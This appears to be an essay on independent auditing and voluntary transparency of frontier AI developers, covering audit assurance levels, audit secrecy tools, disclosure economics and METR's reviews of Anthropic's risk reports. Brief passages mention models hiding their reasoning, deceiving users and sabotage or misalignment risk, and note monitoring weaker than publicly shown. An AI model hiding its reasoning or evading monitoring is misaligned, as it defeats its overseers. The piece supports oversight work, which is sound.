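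Suppose a developer claims that none of the models it runs, for customers or its own staff, will help anyone make a biological weapon.

At AAL-1, specialists might spend three weeks sending requests to two versions of the main product, with the filters on and then off. They could report that they got no useful help from those versions in that time. They would have to trust the company's claim that it sells those versions, and they would know almost nothing about models it uses internally.

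At AAL-2, the auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests and compare statistical signatures of the tested model and the model on sale. They would also read the release checklists and ask staff in several departments whether anyone follows them. This should expose a company that ran its tests five times and reported the best result, but it could miss a version with weaker safeguards that the company built for one customer if that version was not in the sample.

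An AAL-3 auditor could open that customer's version without asking, and would check the company's list of training runs against its records of computing use. A large undisclosed model would show up as unexplained computing time, but a company could still hide it by corrupting the monitoring system that produced those records. At AAL-4, inspectors would arrive unannounced and take some chips apart to look for tampering. They should catch even a fairly small hidden job that stripped the safeguards from a model.

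Higher levels make it harder for the company to deceive the auditor, but the quality of the test questions depends only partly on the level. An experienced biologist working at AAL-1 may learn more than a weaker team at AAL-3 about whether a model's answers would really help someone make a weapon.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In its 2026 exercise with four developers, METR had access to their most capable internal models, which goes beyond AAL-1 at least in that respect. The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and in January Brundage and colleagues described AAL-4 as infeasible.

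### Protecting secrets during an audit

The oldest protection is to have the auditor work at the developer's offices or on a monitored device that the developer issues. Casper and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts from about 80 countries. They add that developers regularly hire one another's researchers, so employees may take more know-how to rivals than auditors would.

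A stricter version lets the auditor read documents on site but take away only notes that the developer has checked. Few secrets leak this way, but the developer learns what caught the auditor's attention and can dispute it line by line before anyone else has read it.

By September 2026, several developers had called for *embedded* evaluators, who work inside the company. That month, over 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators get the same access as a developer's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. Developers feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described two safeguards under discussion. Lab employees would watch the evaluators work, and nobody embedded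 at one lab could work at another at the same time.

Having company staff observe the audit and confining evaluators to one lab would both make the audit worse. Employees are less likely to speak freely with a colleague in the room, and the signatories had asked for candid one-on-one conversations. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent the company from observing the tests at all, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to pass. Evaluators confined to one lab also cannot compare it with others, and few people are qualified to do the work. Barring evaluators from moving to a rival for some months would interfere less with audits, but it would also give the company less protection.

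A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run programs on it remotely instead of admitting them on site. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box* access, because auditors can use gradients and activations and train the model further without being able to copy it. In one variant, the auditor writes tests on a mock model with mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real model and data. Results that seem harmless can still leak confidential information, so someone has to rule on disputed requests. For instance, the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights.

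The auditor also has secrets to protect, especially its test questions, which the developer receives in the mock-model variant. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides need privacy. A *secure enclave* could provide it. This protected part of a chip keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner and can certify which program it is running. The auditor loads the questions into it, the developer loads the weights, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in production. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker.

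A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to trust the hardware. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. The auditor sends a test question.
3. The developer runs the model and returns the answer, with a mathematical proof that weights matching the fingerprint produced it.
4. The auditor checks the proof, which reveals nothing about the weights themselves.

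A developer could use the same technique to prove that it had trained a model on a particular fingerprinted dataset without showing anyone the data. The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method suits a few spot checks on short answers better than long tests of agents. Because the proof covers only what the developer put into it, it also cannot show that the fingerprinted dataset was complete. Nor can it show that customers get their answers from the fingerprinted weights, unless those answers come with proofs as well. Brundage and colleagues place cryptographic records of training at AAL-3 and above, among the tools that still need research.

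### What reaches the public

If an auditor published everything from an audit of the biological weapons claim, other experts could check the reasoning and repeat the tests. But a weapon-maker could also use the published material, and might find the questions and model answers a useful guide. Developers could also train future models on them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* therefore advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the evaluation.

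Readers of a redacted report would get the conclusion and part of the reasoning. They could not judge how much the missing part mattered unless the auditor told them, as METR did in its report on internal models. A fully confidential report might lead the company's board or a regulator to act, but the public would learn at most that an audit had taken place. The company could advertise the audit regardless of what the auditor had found.

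Brundage and colleagues would combine these options by giving the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would let companies redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

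Even a short list of permitted grounds leaves room for conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon expressed similar support. Two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A third person said the boundary is hard to draw because the information a lab considers its most valuable property can be the same information an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. A new training method, for example, might be both a trade secret and the reason a model has learned to hide its reasoning.

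Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot replace auditors as a basis for trusting the most capable systems. They argue that many relevant details are rightly confidential, the rest takes expertise to interpret, and companies should not be the only ones to check their own work. This is too strong as a general rule, since the fairness results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that outsiders can check some claims well with only a working product and enough queries.

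The case against relying on transparency is much stronger when the claims are about what a company did or whether it has disclosed everything. Readers of published test reports cannot tell whether any are missing, but an auditor who can search files, question staff and compare the reports with records of computing use has a fair chance of finding out.

Sceptics can reply that a confidential audit only gives the public a second party to trust, because people who cannot see the evidence cannot check the auditor's reading of it any more than the developer's. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have already attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with risks from AI. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the field's independence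 and the state of its science.

An audit does not remove the need for trust, as sceptics say, but it can reduce how much the public has to take on faith if the auditor publishes the terms of access, the methods, any refused requests and the assurance level. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had and what methods they used. Publishing these details reveals few trade secrets, and it lets readers see whether "no problems found" came from three weeks of queries or a year inside the company. A second auditor with the same access can also repeat the work, which is a better check than relying on the first auditor's reputation.

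The standard also needs to be public. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the US government would show its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models only to the companies taking part. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). While such a framework stays secret, outsiders learn very little from a favourable review under it, because they do not know what the model had to do to pass.

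## Why a developer would open its systems by choice

Opening a system to outsiders takes money and staff time, and the developer gives up some control over what people learn. Firms may still do it without a legal mandate, because customers may treat silence as bad news. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion pushes all but the worst firms to reveal their quality. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

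### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose many developers sell models with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. Customers cannot see the scores, so they pay a price equal to the score they expect.

1. If every developer stays silent, customers expect the average and pay 50.
2. A developer with a score of 80 loses 30 by staying silent, so it publishes, as does every other developer above 50.
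3. Customers now know that a silent developer scores at most 50, so they pay it 25.
4. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing, which cuts the silent price to 12.5.
5. The silent price keeps halving until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the theory and evidence, points out that even a monopolist faces this pressure to disclose, because it comes from sceptical customers rather than rivals. If markets behaved this way, a law requiring disclosure would be a needless expense.

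The argument assumes that sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it for free. It also assumes that quality has a single dimension, that customers will pay for any improvement, and that they draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. None of these strong assumptions is quite true of AI. A model can be good at refusing weapons requests and bad at protecting private data, and its developer may not know how safe it is.

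### Costs and missing evidence

Suppose that proving a score costs 20, in fees, staff time and lost secrets. A developer with a score of x earns x − 20 by publishing. If everyone below x stays silent, the silent price is x/2. At the cut-off, the two are equal:

x − 20 = x/2, so x = 40

Developers with scores below 40 stay silent, and customers pay each of them 20. A developer with a score of 35 knows that customers underrate it, but proving its score would earn it only 15 more.

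A disclosure cost doesn't always stop unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that every firm may still disclose if very bad outcomes are common enough, because customers then treat silence as such a bad sign that withholding hurts a firm more than disclosing. In the paper's model, the firm knows its disclosure cost but outsiders can only guess it. This fits AI well, because when a developer withholds a test report, customers can't tell whether the results were bad or the report would have revealed a valuable training method.

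Missing evidence causes a different problem, which Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free again, but only half of the developers hold any evidence of their score, and outsiders can't tell which half. Developers without evidence have to stay silent, and their average score is 50. A developer with a bad result can hide among them. If holders below a cut-off t stay silent, the silent price is the average over both groups, and a holder at the cut-off earns the same either way:

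t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

The solution is about 41, so holders below that score say nothing even though publishing is free. The more developers hold evidence, the fewer innocent explanations there are for silence, and the lower the cut-off. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines both obstacles. Applied to this example, it gives the following results:

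| Developers holding evidence | Cut-off if disclosure is free | Share of all developers that disclose | Cut-off if disclosure costs 20 | Share of all developers that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 41 | 29% | 63 | 19% |
| Nine in ten | 24 | 68% | 49 | 46% |
| All | 0 | 100% | 40 | 60% |

A law can lead developers to disclose by requiring only the auditing hook. Suppose it required every developer to keep the evidence but let each one decide whether to publish it. In this model, the market would move from the top row to the bottom row. If disclosure were free, all but the very worst developers would then publish. Even with a disclosure cost of 20, the share that disclose would rise from 19% to 60%.

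Silence counts against a developer only if customers know about the duty to keep records and believe that developers comply with it. Otherwise, silence could have an innocent explanation. The record must also reveal quality. A log of filter settings shows what the settings were but not whether the filter worked. The developer also needs a way to prove that it has shown the whole record, not just the favorable parts, which may require an auditor. Finally, the people who would react to silence must be paying customers, which bystanders are not.

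The number of firms that hold evidence may also depend on who sells it. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a profit-seeking certifier that tests goods for their sellers. The certifier's most profitable design leaves some sellers without evidence, so disclosure stays partial. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would take it and publish the result. Similarly, outsiders could learn more about AI systems from a fairly crude safety test that every developer takes than from an excellent one that half of them avoid.

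### Voluntary disclosure in other markets

Salad dressing labels in American supermarkets partly fit the theory. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared labels and sales before and after a 1990 law made nutrition labels, previously voluntary, mandatory. Before the law took effect, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most of the higher-fat ones did not. Dranove and Jin add that fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and that those with the most fat lost significant sales once they had to disclose it. Some shoppers had apparently not inferred from a missing label that a dressing was high in fat.

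Health insurance is closer to AI because patients find it hard to judge the quality of medical care. Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are American insurers that generally cover treatment only by their own network of doctors. In 1991, the nonprofit National Committee for Quality Assurance began accrediting HMOs that applied. Jin, in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, found that only 36% had applied by the end of 1998, although they covered 69% of HMO patients. Applying cost $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 for preparation. But the committee also invited HMOs to publish a standard set of quality scores at no charge, and only about 30% did so each year from 1996 to 1998.

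Many HMOs that published their quality scores soon stopped. McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, followed the 329 that published scores in 1997. A year later, 161 had stopped. After adjustment for plan type and data collection method, the odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high in the worst-scoring third as in the best. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 stopped the next year, and the odds were 5.7 times as high in the worst third.

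The cost of collecting data cannot explain most of these withdrawals, because just over half of the HMOs that withdrew still sent their scores to the committee but kept them from the public. Quality differed widely between HMOs. In the best third of the 1997 group, an average of 74.7% of 13-year-olds had completed their vaccinations, against 32.4% in the worst third. McCormick and colleagues had no direct evidence of executives' reasons, but HMOs that refused publication could still gain accreditation, so refusing did them little harm. The withdrawals also made the published data misleading, since the average published score could rise while care got worse.

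From October 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could have a letter grade posted online for free. Inspectors arrived unannounced and asked the manager, before starting, whether the restaurant wanted its grade posted. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined about 65,000 of these inspections. Only 58% led to a posted grade, yet 49% of the restaurants that declined would have received an A. A developer makes a similar choice if it agrees before an audit to publish whatever the auditor finds.

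Among restaurants graded A, the cleanest were less likely to disclose their grade than those with a few minor violations. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were *countersignalling*, or staying silent to stand apart from competitors that seem eager to prove themselves. Luca and Smith found a similar pattern among business schools, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018): top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and mid-ranked schools the most likely. A famous AI developer might also think its name is proof enough. But the Maricopa figures are weaker evidence against unravelling than they seem, because the county published the detailed inspection results even when a restaurant chose not to disclose its grade.

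Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County provides some support for requiring only the hook. The county graded the restaurants it inspected, but some municipalities made them post the grade and others left posting optional. Jin describes an earlier study she conducted with Leslie, which found large improvements in hygiene under both rules and very little practical difference between them. The same study credited grading with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this effect disappeared with better data and methods. Their reanalysis did not address the comparison between the two posting rules, but it is a reason for caution about how much the grades achieved.

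Experiments can show how people react to silence when trade secrets and reputations play no part. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to reveal private information to others. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and without repeated feedback, many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence. Disasters are rare, so customers of AI developers rarely get such feedback on severe risks, and a developer may never face consequences for its silence.

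### Deciding whether to build a hook

In the models above, a firm either holds evidence or does not. A real developer decides whether to create it, often long before anyone asks. In a simple model of that decision, it builds a hook if

b − k − πD > 0

where b is the gain from greater trust, k is the cost of the hook, π is the chance that its records show a fault, and D is the resulting loss to the developer.

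Suppose that b is $10 million, k is $4 million, D is $80 million and π is 0.1. The expected loss from a damaging record is $8 million, so the developer doesn't build the hook, because doing so would leave it $2 million worse off (10 − 4 − 8 = −2). If outsiders would gain $20 million, perhaps because they could avoid a dangerous product, the hook would bring the developer and outsiders a combined net gain of $18 million. The outsiders could profitably pay the developer $3 million to build it, but they are scattered, and most of them don't know that the hook is missing.

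With these values of b, k and D, a developer builds the hook only if it thinks the chance of a damaging record is below 7.5%, so the developers with the most faults are the least likely to build it. If customers could see which developers had built the hook, they could treat its absence as a warning, and b would rise for the developers that had it. A developer that builds good hooks therefore has a reason to let outsiders confirm that they exist, even if nobody audits the developer that year.

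Cheaper tools would persuade only some developers. If k fell from 4 to 1, the developer in the example would build the hook. But a developer with a 20% chance of a damaging record would refuse even a free hook, because it would expect to lose 16 and gain only 10. For such a developer to accept, b would have to rise or D would have to fall.

D should include only the loss that the record itself causes. If a public accident would reveal a fault anyway, a record that lets the developer fix it first could save money. Developers have the strongest incentive to avoid records of faults that outsiders would otherwise never trace to the model.

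### The advantage of not knowing

A developer that could always hide a bad result would have good reason to test. In the earlier example, where half of developers hold evidence and disclosure is free, a developer with evidence publishes good scores and hides bad ones, so it earns an average of 58.6. A developer without evidence earns 41.4, so evidence is worth 17.2 to a developer that does not yet know its score.

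Now suppose a law makes developers publish all their test results but doesn't make them test. Customers know that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested, so they pay it the average price of 50. A developer that tests must publish its scores whether they are good or bad, so it also earns 50 on average, minus the cost of the test. Developers therefore earn more by not testing. Dranove and Jin credit this point to Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994), and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings.

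Lawsuits can have a similar effect even where no law requires publication. In American civil cases, the other side can usually demand relevant documents a company already holds. Suppose staff saw a model give dangerous instructions in a test, the company launched it anyway, and someone was hurt. The test record could show that the company knew of the risk, which it could have denied if it had never run the test.

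Ignorance is a limited defence, because courts may also ask what a reasonably careful company would have found out. A developer that skips a test every competitor runs may look worse than one that runs it and acts on a bad result. Ignorance therefore protects a developer best where no standard test exists yet, as with many of the newest AI risks.

A developer can avoid learning about problems in its systems without lying or destroying evidence. It might run a narrow test, record only whether the model passed, or delete logs quickly under a policy that also protects users' privacy. Each of these choices has an innocent explanation, such as saving money, so outsiders can't easily tell which developers are avoiding bad news.

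Records can also protect a developer, a benefit the formula above leaves out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will blame the model for harm it did not cause, and that good logs would save the developer 60 in that case. This adds 3 to the value of the hook, raising the result from −2 to +1, so the developer builds the hook.

Bertomeu and colleagues count litigation as a possible cost of either disclosing or staying silent. They found many negative surprises in a sample of earnings forecasts that managers had chosen to publish. Under the classic models, in which the cost of disclosure is the same for every firm, managers would have withheld such news. So companies sometimes volunteer bad news, and an AI developer might do the same if it expected the truth to come out in court.

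### Who might reward openness

The gain in trust, b, is limited by how willing people are to act on the evidence. It is most likely to come from business customers. A bank that builds a service on a model has money at stake and can employ people to read a test report. Jin notes that large employers can similarly hire experts to judge HMOs or persuade HMOs to supply information.

Individuals react much less. In a study that Dranove and Jin describe, published ratings led only 0.7% of retired federal employees to change their health plan. The ratings were worth about $160 a year to each person whose choice they affected, but only $1.11 when averaged over everyone. The effect on a seller can still be large. For example, hospitals that scored far below expectations stood to lose $1.4 million a year in revenue. If AI users are as slow to switch as these retirees, a developer that mainly serves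 consumers will gain little from being auditable.

Customers may also reward the appearance of safety. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms can increase usage through sycophancy and other cues of trustworthiness instead of disclosures that make their products easier to check. The argument is theoretical, but Dranove and Jin cite research showing that websites certified by TRUSTe, an online "trust" authority, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without its certificate. The researcher attributed this to TRUSTe granting certificates without much checking. If customers can't tell a serious audit from a certificate like this, a developer will be tempted to buy the certificate instead.

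Insurers have a more direct interest in the evidence, because they pay when things go wrong. An insurer could charge less to a developer that keeps good logs and admits auditors, and in the worked example a discount of 3 would be enough to make the hook worth building. But an insurer whose policies exclude AI harms has no reason to ask for an audit. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Insurance is less useful for the most extreme risks, because a policy pays only up to a limit and the insurer has little reason to care about losses beyond it.

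Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that nobody has audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits part of public procurement, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence. Audits would remain voluntary, because a developer could decline one and lose the contract. The threat is weaker if only two or three companies make a model good enough for the job, because the government may have to waive the requirement.

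Investors want to know about hidden liabilities before they commit money. Dranove and Jin summarise research finding that companies in industries that depend heavily on outside finance disclose more financial information, and that those that do pay less for loans and equity. Frontier developers need a great deal of capital, so they could have a strong motive to disclose. However, investors can often get the information they need in private. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential acquirers under controlled terms. A developer might therefore build excellent hooks for its investors and never open them to the public.

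Staff may also push for openness. Developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom would prefer an employer that lets outsiders check its safety claims. Good records can protect an employee who raised a concern that managers ignored. But employees have to do the extra documentation, and those who own shares would bear part of D.

Press attention could either encourage or deter openness. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), which uses game theory, concludes that journalists who investigate developers can act as a "soft" form of regulation, but that this depends heavily on the cost of investigating. Auditing hooks reduce that cost. A developer that behaves well may gain from the attention, but it also becomes the easiest company to criticise because its faults, unlike its competitors', are on record.

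Developers may also open their systems to prevent stricter rules. Bederson and colleagues observe that disclosure in many markets typically stays incomplete until a government requires it or threatens to. If an industry can point to working audits, legislators may leave it alone or adopt the standard it already meets. For example, two trade associations founded the accreditor of HMOs in 1979, and Jin argues that it had a reason to be honest because it hoped to become the main accreditor if governments made accreditation compulsory. This motive lasts only while the threat of regulation is credible, so a developer that opened its systems to avoid a law can close them again once the bill fails.

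### Secrecy, speed and closed rivals

Bertomeu and colleagues point out that the harm to a firm from losing its secrets depends on how easily others can copy its innovations, which outsiders may not know. A developer whose lead rests on a simple training trick could lose it after one careless disclosure, while one whose lead rests on owning more chips is at less risk. The developers with the most advanced methods may therefore be among the most reluctant to open their systems, even if their models are safe.

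Audits also take time. Logging can run in the background, but a developer that waits for an outside review before each release gives its competitors a chance to catch up. A three-week review would use up almost a quarter of a three-month lead. A developer can avoid the delay by letting the review continue after release, but then customers start using the model before the outside review is finished.

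Publishing once can also lead people to expect later results. If a developer reports an excellent result for this year's model and says nothing about next year's, people will suspect that the newer model did badly. The economist Michael Grubb has argued that even a high-quality firm may stay silent from the start for this reason. Bederson and colleagues looked for the effect among Maricopa's restaurants and did not find it, and the many HMOs that stopped publishing evidently thought they could do so without serious harm. The effect may matter more for AI developers, since people compare each new model with the previous one.

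The first developer to open its systems also has to teach customers what the results mean, and its competitors benefit from that teaching for free. Its disclosures may even reduce trust in the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this idea to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others. An AI developer that openly described how its model deceives users might likewise make customers wary of all such models, including its own.

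Whether openness spreads depends on how b and D change when rivals also open up. In the worked example, a developer that opens up alone loses 2. If its rivals also disclosed their faults, its own might seem less shocking, and D might fall from 80 to 50. The hook would then be worth 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, and the developer would build it. The industry could then settle with everyone open or everyone closed, because in either case no developer would want to switch alone.

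But openness also distinguishes a developer less when its rivals are open too. If b fell from 10 to 8 as well, the hook would be worth −1, and the developer would stay closed even if its rivals were open. Jin found signs of this among HMOs. The earliest disclosures came in the most competitive markets, but by the end of 1998 the share of HMOs that disclosed was lower in areas with more HMOs. She concludes that HMOs disclosed to stand out, so one HMO's disclosure could make disclosing less attractive to its competitors. Competition may therefore lead one developer to open its systems without leading the whole industry to do so.

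## What voluntary transparency has delivered

In July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to guard the weights of unreleased models, to reward people who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

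### Scores on the 2023 commitments

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, keeping the original wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item, and the whole team then settled their disagreements.

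The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did well where publishing helped them sell, and all 16 described their models' capabilities. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but it cannot be above 21% with eleven zeros and no company on full marks.) At least one company had published adequate evidence for each item under this commitment, so the others could presumably have said more, although some secrecy about security is sensible because a full account would help thieves.

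The next-lowest score was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for this score, because a reward works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

A company could have kept every promise and still received zeros and a low score in this study, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The study is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can check the promises than of whether companies kept them. It also cannot show what effect the commitments had. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers scored higher because their business practices fitted the commitments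 better.

The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 pairs, partly because some promises were too vague for them to tell what was required. One of these was a general promise to protect children. Meta earned that point for working with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting such abuse there. A promise like this provides no standard for an auditor to check against. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would prove compliance, and that companies report what they have done, perhaps six months after signing.

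### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies publish, regardless of what they have promised. Academics at Stanford and other universities introduced it in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) with 100 indicators. These cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model's risks and test results, and how people use it after release. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The researchers score disclosures without auditing them, so a company could earn a point with a false statement.

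| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; the researchers' search for six |

The average score rose in 2024 largely because the researchers asked developers for reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that 14 of the 19 contacted sent one. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several companies earned points easily by explaining that they had not used human labour to create training data. Other disclosures were more valuable, including the first public figures for the computing power used for some companies' main models.

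Most of that gain had disappeared by the next edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the fall as a deterioration. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, also did not submit reports.

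These changes probably don't account for the whole fall. Mistral lost 37 points, more than two-thirds of its score, and its missing report could explain some of that. But Meta submitted a report and still lost 29 points, half its score, while OpenAI lost 14. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most open in 2023 and the two least open in 2025. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained among the three highest scorers.

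Companies reveal least about their training data and computing power, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. They publish many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model with a high score solved the problems or had already seen the answers. For many of these subjects, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

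IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the theory that business customers are the most likely to reward openness. The five Frontier Model Forum members that the researchers scored all landed in the middle, although they had scored near the top on the White House commitments. The different questions probably explain this, since a company can satisfy many of the White House items by describing a safety programme, whereas the index also covers its data sources and computing power. Wan and colleagues think that the big developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

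The index is annual, and the 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Its scores therefore predate the outside assessments and federal pledges of 2026.

### Outside assessment by invitation

Some developers also invite outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members do this. Some assessors check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, examining whether those tests measure the intended danger, or reviewing whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe. Others use their own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards.

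Rerunning tests is expensive, so assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. The Forum reports that these reruns often expose subtle problems, such as mistakes in how the developer ran a test, or a model whose answers change with small differences in wording. A developer acting in good faith can miss such problems, so outside assessment can improve safety work even if nobody suspects the company of hiding anything.

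The Forum's account is less useful as a record of what companies have done, because it covers approaches that members have "used or considered" without specifying which company did what, or how often. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they may investigate, and the Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need. It also acknowledges that few organisations can carry out these assessments, and that the results are hard to compare without technical standards.

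Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR sent the company a list of questions about whether the test results might be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the capabilities it had measured. But that extra confidence depended on OpenAI answering honestly.

In 2026, METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and published its conclusions, some of them critical. In its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately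 support the conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from the same model automating research.

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

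METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. Its main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Its agreement is much less reassuring than it first seems, because an argument from limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable.

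Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and no way to know it. METR's review corrected this impression in general terms, but the examples stayed private.

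On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team. The company gave them desks and computers and kept no veto over their risk analysis, according to the Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues, who had agreed to their review earlier, did not have this access.

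Better access does not guarantee that the public sees more. From August to October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

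METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had persuaded METR. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of how strong that evidence was.

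### The federal pledges of 2026

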